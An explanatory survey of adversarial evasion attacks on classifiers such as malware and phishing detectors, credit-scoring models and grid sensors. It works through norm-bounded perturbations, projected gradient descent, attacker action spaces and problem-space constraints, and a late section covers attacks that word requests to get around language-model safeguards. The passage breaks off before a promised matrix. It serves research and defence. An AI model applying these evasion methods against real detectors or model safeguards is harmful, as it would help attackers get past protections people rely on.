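# What an attacker may change: adversarial attacks on malware detectors, data records and sensors

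## Evasion attacks and the small-change assumption

An evasion attack is a change to an input that causes a trained machine-learning model to misjudge it. For example, a spammer may reword a message until the filter lets it through, or a malware author may alter a program until a scanner passes it as harmless. Corrupting the data from which a model learns is a separate kind of attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls "poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

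Most research on evasion has dealt with photographs, and it has mostly assumed that the attacker may alter any pixel, but only slightly. This assumption turns the attack into a clean mathematical problem, but it depends on two properties of pixels that programs, financial records and sensor readings mostly lack.

Researchers were defeating simple spam filters by 2004, according to NIST, before attacks on image classifiers appeared. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to search for evasive inputs with calculus instead of guesswork. One group used images, and the other used malicious PDF files, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the date of the online posting).

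### A score and a threshold

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "malicious" and "legitimate". It works from numbers that describe the input, called features, such as the brightness of a pixel, an applicant's income, or the number of outside functions a program calls. Many classifiers turn the features into a single score and compare it with a decision threshold. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so a negative score means "legitimate" and a positive one means "malicious".

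The simplest score is linear. The classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and adds a constant:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

For example, a detector might have three features with weights 3, −1 and −2, and flag any input that scores above 0. An attacker's input scores 4. Adding one unit of the first feature raises the score by 3, while adding one unit of the second lowers it by 1 and one unit of the third lowers it by 2.

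Now suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most 1, up or down. Lowering the first feature by 1 takes 3 points off the score, raising the second by 1 takes off 1 point, and raising the third by 1 takes off 2 points. Together these changes lower the score from 4 to −2, and the detector lets the input through.

A drop of just over 4 would have been enough. Biggio and colleagues explain that an attacker should still go further, because an input that barely crosses the threshold will be caught if the defender moves the threshold slightly. At −2, this input would still evade detection if the threshold moved to −1.

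The attacker in the example knew the weights, so this was a white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the model. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption and says the reason for making it is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be numerical scores or just the final labels. With less information, the attacker needs more trial and error, but NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

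Another black-box method avoids most of the querying. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and uses the result against the real model. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for attacks between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker knows, for example, which features the model uses but not its weights.

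### Measuring a small change

For images, researchers usually state the problem in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the change. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

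maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For a malicious input, raising the loss means lowering the suspicion score, so the three-feature attack above is an example of this problem. The bars ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number for their overall size, and ε is the largest size allowed. A change within this limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three commonly used norms. L0 is the number of features changed, regardless of the size of each change. L2 is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature, so a limit of ε allows every feature to change by up to ε. The choice of norm matters a good deal, as the three-feature detector shows when the limit is 1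 under each norm.

| Limit of 1 under | What the attacker may do | Best change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | change one feature by any amount | first feature down by 4/3 or more | 0 or lower: evades |
| L2 | move a straight-line distance of 1 | (−0.80, +0.27, +0.53) | 0.26: still flagged |
| L∞ | move every feature by up to 1 | (−1, +1, +1) | −2: evades |

So with the same input and numerical limit, the same detector resists attack under one norm and fails under the other two. A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without the norm and the limit.

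The L∞ case has a general rule behind it. Feature i changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. If δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, the largest drop it can produce is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving the feature against the sign of its weight. Adding up over all features gives

largest reduction = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With ε = 1 and the weights above, that is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The smallest ε that evades is 4/6, or two thirds. Adding the terms assumes that the attacker can make all the best individual changes at the same time, which may not hold.

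In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum to explain why imperceptible changes can greatly alter a model's output. If the weights have average size m and there are n features, the score can move by εmn. The cap ε does not grow with n, so in an image with thousands of features, many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score. They tested a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered images to 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of its range.

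### Projected gradient descent

In a linear model the best direction is the same everywhere, so one step reaches the optimum. In a neural network the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the best direction changes as the input moves. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes many short steps. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each feature, and moves every feature a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the permitted region around x, the attacker moves it to the nearest point inside (the "projection") before taking the next step.

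PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change available. To see whether it comes close, Mądry and colleagues ran it on a handful of images from 100,000 random starting positions inside the permitted region. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. This is decent evidence about image networks under an L∞ limit, but it does not cover inputs for which the permitted region has a different shape.

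The setting is still the standard test for images. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review and testing framework, credits Mądry and colleagues with the usual benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In that benchmark ε is 8/255, so an attacker may change each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by up to 8. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models hardened against attacks of this type, the newest from 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack.

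ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is harder. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% for four strong hardened models when each colour value could change by up to four steps. They then removed the small-change limit and generated images on which pairs of these models confidently disagreed. People asked to choose between the two categories mostly agreed with one another, but on the images built around its own disagreements, each model matched their choices about half the time, the level expected by chance. Resisting small changes to ordinary photographs had not given the models human-like category boundaries for other images.

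### Why pixels suit the problem

An attacker who has an image file can change any pixel without having to change the others. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) identifies this full control as the field's default assumption. The adding-up in the rule above relies on it.

The second property is that almost any combination of pixel values is still an image file. It may look like static, but software will open it and a classifier will accept it as input. The only hard rule is that each value must stay between 0 and 255, and an attacker can enforce that by clipping each pixel separately. Whatever changes PGD makes, the clipped result is therefore an image the attacker could submit.

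There is also a reason to focus on small changes. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a classifier should not respond differently to two images whose difference is too small to be stored. Somewhat larger limits are used to approximate "looks the same to a person". Carlini and Wagner accept this approximation but acknowledge that no norm measures human perception perfectly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that real attackers need to keep their changes small at all.

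### A program, a loan and a set of meters

Neither condition holds for programs. The attacker cannot set a program's features at will, because the program needs some of what they record. Biggio and colleagues note that removing content from PDF malware is not feasible, and that adding content may change several features at once. Some combinations of feature values are also impossible. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) describes a malware dataset in which some features mark whether a Windows program imports a particular function, and another gives its total number of imports. If an attack switches on twenty of the markers but leaves the total at twelve, no program can have the resulting features. Even when the values are consistent, the attacker has to deliver a working program that produces them,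 and there is generally no way to run the feature map, the procedure that turns a program into numbers, in reverse.

In a loan record the trouble is often arithmetic. The lending data that Simonetto and colleagues used ties the monthly installment I to the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = A × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly installment of 332.14. If the amount rises to 10,100, the installment must rise to 335.46. PGD doesn't enforce this relationship. It moves each number in whichever direction raises the model's loss, so the installment no longer matches the loan's terms.

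Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD, which ignores the rules that valid records must follow, against a neural network on 4,000 loan applications from the "rejected" class. The attack fooled the network on 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records was a valid loan. On traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), PGD fooled a second network every time and again produced nothing valid. Counting only how often the attack succeeded would make the second network look defenceless, even though no attacker could send those inputs.

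The image method sometimes produces outputs that obey the rules of the domain. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, a 2021 study of network-intrusion and phishing data, found that up to 82% of PGD's outputs broke those rules. The method is more misleading when the rules are stricter.

Loan records also fail the first condition, since an applicant can misstate an income but cannot rewrite the lender's own files. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) therefore limited their attacks to features an applicant can change. Norms are also a poor guide to how much a change affects a record's meaning. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes one field, the smallest possible change under L0, but the record then describes a person in quite different circumstances, as *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine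 Learning* (2025) points out.

Correct readings from linked meters must be consistent with physical laws. Suppose one power line carries 10 megawatts into a junction and two others carry 6 and 4 out, each with its own meter. An attacker who has reached only the first meter makes it read 11. The L∞ change is 1, which is within a limit of 1. But if losses are negligible, the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out, so readings of 11 in and 10 out can't all be correct.

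*PowerFDNet* (2022) describes the routine check that grid operators use for this. Software estimates the state of the grid from all the readings, works out what each meter should have shown, and subtracts that from the actual reading to get the residual. It then divides each residual by the meter's normal error, squares the results, adds them up, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. In the junction example, the best-fitting estimate spreads the missing megawatt evenly, leaving a residual of a third of a megawatt at each meter. If the meters' normal error is about 0.1 megawatts, the total comes to 33, well above the threshold of 3.84 for a 5% false alarm rate.

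The check needs no machine learning and does not depend on a classifier's output. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial systems that run such physical rules as an independent layer alongside a trained anomaly detector. An attacker who got the false reading of 11 past the detector would still have set off the alarm.

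## What the attacker is allowed to submit

ε limits how far an attacker may move from an original input. Using this limit assumes that there is an original, that someone other than the attacker chose it, and that the attacker has a reason to stay close to it. For many real attacks, at least one of these assumptions is false. A spammer, for example, can lay out an advertisement in any way that gets past the filter, and nobody will compare the result with an earlier version.

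Gilmer and colleagues begin with the attacker's action space, the set of inputs that the attacker is able and willing to submit. They describe five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker has to start from a particular input and in what the submitted input must preserve.

### Five action spaces

| Action space | Given starting point? | What must survive | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | yes | everything a person could notice | none found |
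| Content-preserving perturbation | yes | the particular content of that input | pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | no | the look or sound of a genuine input | voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | no | a required content or function | image spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | no | nothing | stolen phone |

A content-preserving attacker who starts with a photograph of one cat must submit a recognisable picture of that same cat, while a content-constrained attacker who needs a picture of a cat can submit a picture of any cat.

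In the boxing match example, the attacker wants to stream a pay-per-view fight to people who have not paid, and a copyright system compares each stream with the original. The attacker must start from that particular fight but can alter the video, because viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have even filmed a television screen.

A spammer sending image spam, an advertisement in the form of a picture, does not have to start from a given image. Any version of the advertisement that gets past the filter will do, so the spammer can draw one from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues put malware in the same class, because the attacker can use any program that runs and delivers its payload, the part that does the harm.

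Attacks on voice assistants are harder to classify. The attacker hides a command to a home speaker in a voicemail message or a television advertisement, hoping to unlock a door or buy something. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is in the room and the device does not confirm the order aloud. An attacker who is not worried about a spoken confirmation has little reason to worry about a strange noise before it, so the action space becomes unconstrained. It is also unconstrained for a thief who wants to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone. The thief may have to make a physical object to hold up to the camera, but the object does not have to look innocent to anybody.

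Four of the five spaces nest inside one another. If the starting input carries the required content, every indistinguishable change to it preserves that content, every content-preserving change yields an input that a content-constrained attacker could submit, and an unconstrained attacker could submit any of these. More options cannot make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can ignore them. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results. If a defence appears to hold up better against the stronger of two attackers, the attack used to test it probably missed inputs that would have succeeded. The space of non-suspicious inputs does not fit this order, because a message can look exactly like spam and still deliver its advertisement.

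### Who is looking

The people who see or hear an input may want different things. Viewers of the pirated fight collaborate with the attacker and accept any change that leaves the fight watchable. When someone posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them, the people who come across the post neither help nor hinder the attacker, but the harassment fails unless they can recognise the victim.

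Suppose cameras at a building compare every face with a list of banned people, and guards who don't know those faces watch the entrances. An intruder on the list may wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. The disguise doesn't have to resemble the intruder's own face, because the guards have never seen it. Without the guards, the attack is unconstrained. If the intruder must instead pass for one particular employee, a disguise that fools both the camera and the guard is more useful than a trick that fools only the camera.

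A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect visitors' passwords, so it has to get past the detector and then deceive the person who sees it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested how well people spot such pages. Each of 470 participants rated 15 screenshots as legitimate or phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

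| Phishing pages shown | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no evasive change | 51% |
| Typos added | 85% |
| Images added at the foot, password shown in plain text, or new background | 50–56% |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Participants caught typos, which alter a few characters, but mostly missed a new background, which repaints much of the screen. Of the 89 comments that the researchers coded on pages with a new background, three mentioned it. Participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so people in ordinary use would probably do worse. The comparison is useful because it shows that a change's size in pixels can be a bad guide to whether it arouses suspicion.

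Sometimes the target of an attack is also the one who detects it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every automated layer of security. The sample includes only messages that somebody recognised, so it cannot show how many others succeeded.

### Changes that have to be visible

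Suppose a spammer adds an advertisement to a holiday photograph that any filter would pass. The advertisement has to be visible enough to read, because one too faint to notice would get through the filter but wouldn't sell anything. A rule that allows only invisible changes would therefore exclude every attack that is useful to the spammer.

An attacker who starts from a picture that already carries the message can make small changes, but has no reason to make only small ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested larger changes on a defence that Mądry and colleagues built for handwritten digits. The defence assumes that each pixel, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes by at most 0.3, and by 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and the pixels close to it alone and changed the background as much as they liked. Every digit stayed legible, and the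 network's accuracy under attack was zero.

Another attack was simply to draw a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

The norm of a change has little to do with whether the image stays legible. These images are 28 pixels square, so a white line one pixel wide across a black row changes 28 pixels by 1. Any reader would ignore the line, but its L∞ size is 1, more than three times the limit of 0.3, so the defence doesn't cover it. The defence does cover changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, even though that change has an L2 size of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4, compared with √28, or about 5.3, for the line.

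Raising ε would not have solved the problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a limit large enough to allow their background changes would also allow pictures of other digits, for which the original label would be wrong.

### The argument against norm-bounded defences

These results belong to a broader argument about defences that researchers design and test against changes smaller than ε. Reconstructed as premises, it runs:

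1. A defence improves security only if it stops something that a real attacker would do.
2. Real attackers do not need their changes to be indistinguishable from an original.
3. Even if they did, norms would measure what people notice badly.
4. Attackers who may exceed the limit have other ways in, and a defence that works inside the limit does not close them.

Robustness to changes of size at most ε is not, by itself, evidence of security, though small changes may still be worth studying for other reasons.

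Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and reported in 2018 that they had found no compelling case. The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign or knock it over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or keep using it for longer, but an obvious change may work where a subtle one fails.

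Advertisement blockers that work from a page's appearance are a better candidate, because publishers have money at stake and a person looks at every page. *AdVersarial* (2018) describes altered advertisements, labels and other web content that misled seven such detectors every time. A publisher would certainly prefer the altered advertisement to look normal, but the publisher also designs the advertisement, and a faint texture would not stop it from selling. This is therefore a content-constrained attack with a preference for subtlety. The example does not contradict the premise, although one group's failure to find a case is weaker support than a reason why none could exist.

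Hardly anyone defends norms as a measure of what people notice. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most photographs it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

In another attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs, without changing them, until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part of the paper. He argued that attackers benefit from errors that are easy to find and repeat, however many there are, so a defender should weigh the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs against how often attacks are likely to occur.

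That weighing takes one line of algebra. If a model's accuracy is a on ordinary inputs and r under attack, and attackers supply a fraction p of all inputs, its overall accuracy is

(1 − p)a + pr

Suppose an undefended model scores 95% on ordinary inputs and 0% under attack, while a hardened one scores 90% and 50%. The hardened model loses 5 points on ordinary inputs and gains 50 on attacks, so it has higher overall accuracy when attackers supply more than 5/55, or about 9%, of inputs. In a real comparison that the paper reprints, a hardened model was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs. The 7.1% figure depends on those attackers keeping within the small-change limit, which is the point in dispute.

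#### Three replies

One reply is that withstanding small changes is a minimum test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though they accept that passing it does not make a model safe. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

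The reasoning is sound where the attacker could submit any small change, as the pirate can by altering any pixel of the stream. But none of the altered loan applications in Simonetto and colleagues' work was valid, so a model can fail the minimum test there and still be safe from everyone who has to submit a valid application. Carlini and colleagues allow for this exception when they observe that a malware attack need not be small, as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour.

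Another reply is that the small-change problem is a tractable proxy. Researchers can state it exactly and compare defences on it, which they can't easily do with a constraint like "the viewers can still enjoy the fight". Goodfellow and colleagues had meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, by 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the measure and did not seem to carry over. However, Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue from theory and experiments that errors under small deliberate changes and under random noise have the same underlying cause, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. That makes small changes a reasonable proxy for corrupted images, but it gives little support for using the proxy with programs, where random noise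 mostly produces files that do not run.

The third reply is that small changes are interesting whether or not anyone attacks with them, which does not conflict with the argument. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. Gilmer and colleagues themselves suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning. A paper that does so has to drop only its opening claim that the work protects someone.

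### What real attackers do

The first premise depends on what attackers do, and much of the evidence comes from phishing. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to judge. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that they describe as decades old and still effective.

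The sample of 9,000 contains only pages close to the decision threshold, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector with high confidence. A careful attacker aims for such a page by going well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues had advised. A finished web page also doesn't show how it was made, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

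Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger collection. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, they used 451,000 real phishing pages to test detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands, and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Many attackers had made obvious changes, such as recolouring a logo, leaving it out or, on one page, writing the name Facebook in capitals. In the 2024 version of the paper, 76% of the pages that one of the detectors missed had evaded it with basic modifications. The same version describes another Facebook imitation whose logo looks authentic but differs in places that seem to matter to the detector and that people are less likely to notice. That could be a deliberate, subtle attack, but a single page is weak evidence.

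Later work often repeats the finding without adding to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as finding no confirmed gradient-based attack and argues that the practical threat is simple changes made without access to the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real attacks. In some, success would not have helped the attacker, and in others the attackers were academics acting without malice.

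An attacker can search for evasive inputs without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who runs random trials and keeps whichever candidate does best. This attacker could find many of the same inputs as one who uses gradients, but more slowly. The evidence therefore counts against one method of finding evasive inputs, and more strongly against the idea that attackers limit themselves to small changes, but it gives no reason to think that detectors are hard to evade.

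The time and queries an attack takes explain much of how attackers behave. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings were hidden, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winning attack needed fewer queries, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so a criminal who pays for working hours might choose the third-placed team's attack. Long searches are harder against Facebook's spam detector because its outer layers aim to block bulk attempts and attackers don't see the outcome at once, so they may not learn which change worked.

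### Can malware have a starting point?

Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would take a malicious file at random and make only small edits to it, when a vast range of changes would preserve its function. At least two of the defence papers they reviewed assumed such an attacker and capped the number of features changed.

Whether an attack on a malware detector is content-constrained or content-preserving depends on what the attacker has. Someone who wrote a program and keeps its source code can write another that does the same job, so the attack is content-constrained and doesn't have to start from a particular file. Someone who bought or copied a finished program may be able to alter only that file. In that case the attack is content-preserving, and the attacker must preserve what the program does.

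Some malware authors fall between these cases because they could rewrite their program but would rather not spend the time. An attacker's action space depends on what the attacker is willing to do as well as what the attacker can do. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the head of Sophos AI, the research arm of a security company, as saying that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than finding an evasive input. An author who already owns such a tool has the larger action space at little extra cost.

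An attacker who can write new malware can be much more likely to succeed than one who must use a particular file. Suppose researchers test a detector on many malicious files and find a change that evades it, while keeping the malware working, for only 1% of them. An attacker who must use one file, picked at random, has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can write 100 unrelated versions, each with the same chance, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of getting at least one through. Versions by one attacker would resemble one another, so the true probability would be lower. An experiment that modifies existing files can therefore show that a detector is weak against both kinds of attacker, but it can show resistance only to the attacker who cannot write a new file.

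### When meaning sets the limit

Attacks on language models have revived the dispute in a new form. The attacker words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant to prevent. Rando and colleagues explain that there is no natural ε here because some answers are unacceptable whatever the request was. With image classifiers, replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label and is not an attack, so researchers needed a rule to keep the picture the same. An attacker of a language model has no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text.

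Whether an attack counts depends on the meaning of the model's answer. If a model merely repeats a harmful sentence that the user typed in, the user has gained nothing, and Rando and colleagues do not count this as a meaningful weakness. But somebody has to decide which answers do count. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that people disagree about what is harmful, and that neither mathematical norms nor a count of edited characters captures what a text means. They write that the limits on image attacks were incomplete, but that researchers could at least compute with them.

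They also describe a check on defences that works for images but is unreliable for language models. An attacker with no limit on changes to an image should always win, if only by substituting a different image, so if a defence appears to survive, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2025 that even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without considerable manual effort. A failed attack might therefore mean that the model was strong or that the search was weak, and the experiment could not show which.

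In 2018 the complaint was that researchers were studying a precisely defined problem that matched no real attacker, but by 2025 it was that their work on realistic attackers lacked a precise problem. Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has finally taken on real security. They accept that demonstrating an attack is worthwhile when the harm is clear, but for scientific progress they would still prefer narrow problems with exact rules.

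Measuring whether content is preserved was already difficult for images. According to a blog post replying to Gilmer and colleagues, "content-preserving" has no meaning until an outside observer decides which inputs count as the same, and writing down that judgement may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Only part of this objection applies to programs. Two programs can differ in almost every byte and still do the same job, and an engineer can run both to look for differences in what they do.

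## From changed features to a working object

An attacker modifies a program's file, but the detector classifies a list of numbers that other software has extracted from that file. The real objects, such as programs, messages or network connections, make up the problem space, and the lists of numbers that represent them make up the feature space.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) illustrates the difference with a detector that takes as input a summary of each network connection, including its duration. A researcher working in the feature space can raise the duration by editing the number, but an attacker working in the problem space has to change the malware so that its connections last longer. The attacker would need control of the detection system to edit the summary directly, and would then have little reason to evade it.

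The extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of how feature space and problem space relate. The paper first appeared in 2020, and researchers studying malware detectors have since both built on its account and disputed it.

### Why the feature map does not run backwards

Let z be a real object and φ the feature map, so that x = φ(z) is the object's list of features. A transformation T turns z into another object, T(z). An attacker may apply several transformations in a row, and T can also stand for the whole sequence. After the attack, the model receives φ(T(z)).

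A feature-space attack leaves T out. The researcher looks for a change δ that gives x + δ a low enough score, without asking which object has those features. This omission would not matter if φ had an inverse, because the attacker could then compute the object from the features.

For software, φ usually has no inverse, for two reasons. Different programs can have the same features, since a feature list omits most of what is in a file. Some feature lists also match no program, such as one that marks twenty imported functions as present but gives their total as twelve.

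An attacker does not need an inverse if φ is differentiable, meaning that calculus can trace how a tiny change in the object alters the features. For example, a neural network for photographs computes internal features from the pixels. Nobody can recover the exact photograph from those features, but an attacker can follow the gradient back through them to learn which pixels to change. This does not work for software, because a program cannot contain 0.3 of a function call, and feature extraction consists largely of parsing, counting and looking things up, which have no useful gradient.

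In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) studied models that identify a programmer from coding style and found that the mismatch causes two problems. First, moving a single variable declaration three lines down changes a whole series of features, so it is hard to alter just one on purpose. Second, a researcher can easily compute a feature list that would move a program towards another author's style, but the list may describe code that the programming language does not allow.

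### Four constraints on a real change

Cortellazzi and colleagues sort the requirements on a real attack into four kinds. One is the set of available transformations, 𝒯, which contains the changes the attacker can make. For example, an attacker who has only the finished file may be limited to an add-only attack, which can add features but not remove them.

The modified object must also do what the attacker needs, a requirement called preserved semantics. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. The formal definition therefore uses a collection of automated tests, Υ, and treats the original object z and the modified object T(z) as equivalent if they give the same result on every test. This makes the definition usable, but objects it treats as equivalent may still behave differently in ways the tests don't detect.

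Plausibility means a person who inspects the object finds nothing odd about it. The tests for this, Π, are mostly manual. Quiring and colleagues, for example, ruled out junk code and unusual syntax, then showed their altered programs to 15 people, who had difficulty telling them from unaltered ones.

Finally, the change has to survive preprocessing, the clean-up a defender may apply to the input before it reaches the model. A defender can delete code that never runs or filter noise out of a recording. If this removes the part of the change that fools the model, the attack fails. For this reason, Quiring and colleagues did not rely on changes to indentation or spacing, which any code-formatting tool can standardise.

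The combined constraints, which Cortellazzi and colleagues write as Γ, do not limit the size of the change. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) calls preserving a program's function a hard constraint and the total amount of modification a soft one.

The three-feature detector from the beginning of the report shows how much the constraints can exclude. Its weights are 3, −1 and −2, and it flags any score above 0. Suppose its added constant is 1 and a malicious program has the feature counts (2, 1, 1). The program's score is 6 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 4, so the detector flags it. Each of the feature lists below would evade the detector, but only the last belongs to a program the attacker could use.

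| New features | Score | In the problem space |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3.5) | −1 | No transformation adds half an item |
| (0, 1, 1) | −2 | The program needs both items that feature 1 counts |
| (2, 9, 1) | −4 | An analyst notices eight pointless additions |
| (2, 1, 3) | 0 | The defender's clean-up removes the two added items |
| (2, 5, 1) | 0 | The program works, looks normal and survives clean-up |

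Researchers can translate some of these constraints into rules on the features, and Cortellazzi and colleagues write these rules as Ω. The rules can require whole numbers, forbid a feature's value from decreasing, or tie one column of a record to another. Other constraints have no counterpart in the feature space. If file size is not one of the model's features, for instance, an implausibly large program may still have ordinary features. The rules in Ω are therefore usually looser than the constraints in Γ.

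### The optimisation problem

With g as the suspicion score, the attacker's problem is to

minimise g(φ(T(z))) over all T in 𝒯

subject to

z and T(z) giving the same result on τ, for every test τ in Υ

π(T(z)) = 1, for every test π in Π

A(T(z)) = T(z), for every clean-up step A in Λ

The top line, read from the inside out, describes how the attacker transforms the object, the feature map turns the result into numbers, and the model scores those numbers. The attack succeeds if the score falls below the threshold. In the image problem the attacker chose δ directly, but here the attacker chooses the transformation T, which determines how the features change.

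The τ line stands for preserved semantics. The π line stands for plausibility, where 1 means that the object passes the inspection. The last line requires every clean-up step to leave the modified object unchanged.

Taken literally, that last requirement is stricter than an attacker needs. Compression slightly alters even an untampered recording, so no recording would satisfy the equation. The attack succeeds if the recording still evades the model and keeps its content after compression.

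### Side-effect features

In the table, adding two items to feature 3 failed because the clean-up removed them. Suppose an added item survives if the attacker also adds a supporting part that connects it to the rest of the program, and that each supporting part raises feature 1 by one. Going by feature 3's weight alone, each added item should lower the score by 2. But its supporting part raises the score by 3, so the score rises by 3 − 2 = 1.

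Feature 1 is a side-effect feature here. It changes only because the modified program must still satisfy its constraints. If η stands for all such changes together, the features of the modified object are

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

For two additions, δ is (0, 0, 2) and η is (2, 0, 0). The attacker expected a score of 0 and gets 6, so the program now looks more malicious than before the attack. Each addition to feature 2 lowers the score by only 1 but has no side effects in this example, so feature 2 is the better choice. Four such additions give the program in the last row of the table.

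Side effects can also help the attacker. If the supporting part had raised feature 2 instead of feature 1, each addition would have lowered the score by 3. The features in η follow from what the object needs to work and pass inspection, so they do not systematically raise or lower the score.

The formal account treats η as generally infeasible to compute in advance, because the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. For example, one program may already contain the supporting part that another lacks. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) disagree in *DroidBreaker*, and record the effects of every transformation in a matrix E, with a row for each feature and a column for each transformation. For the example above, the matrix and its effect on the score are as follows.

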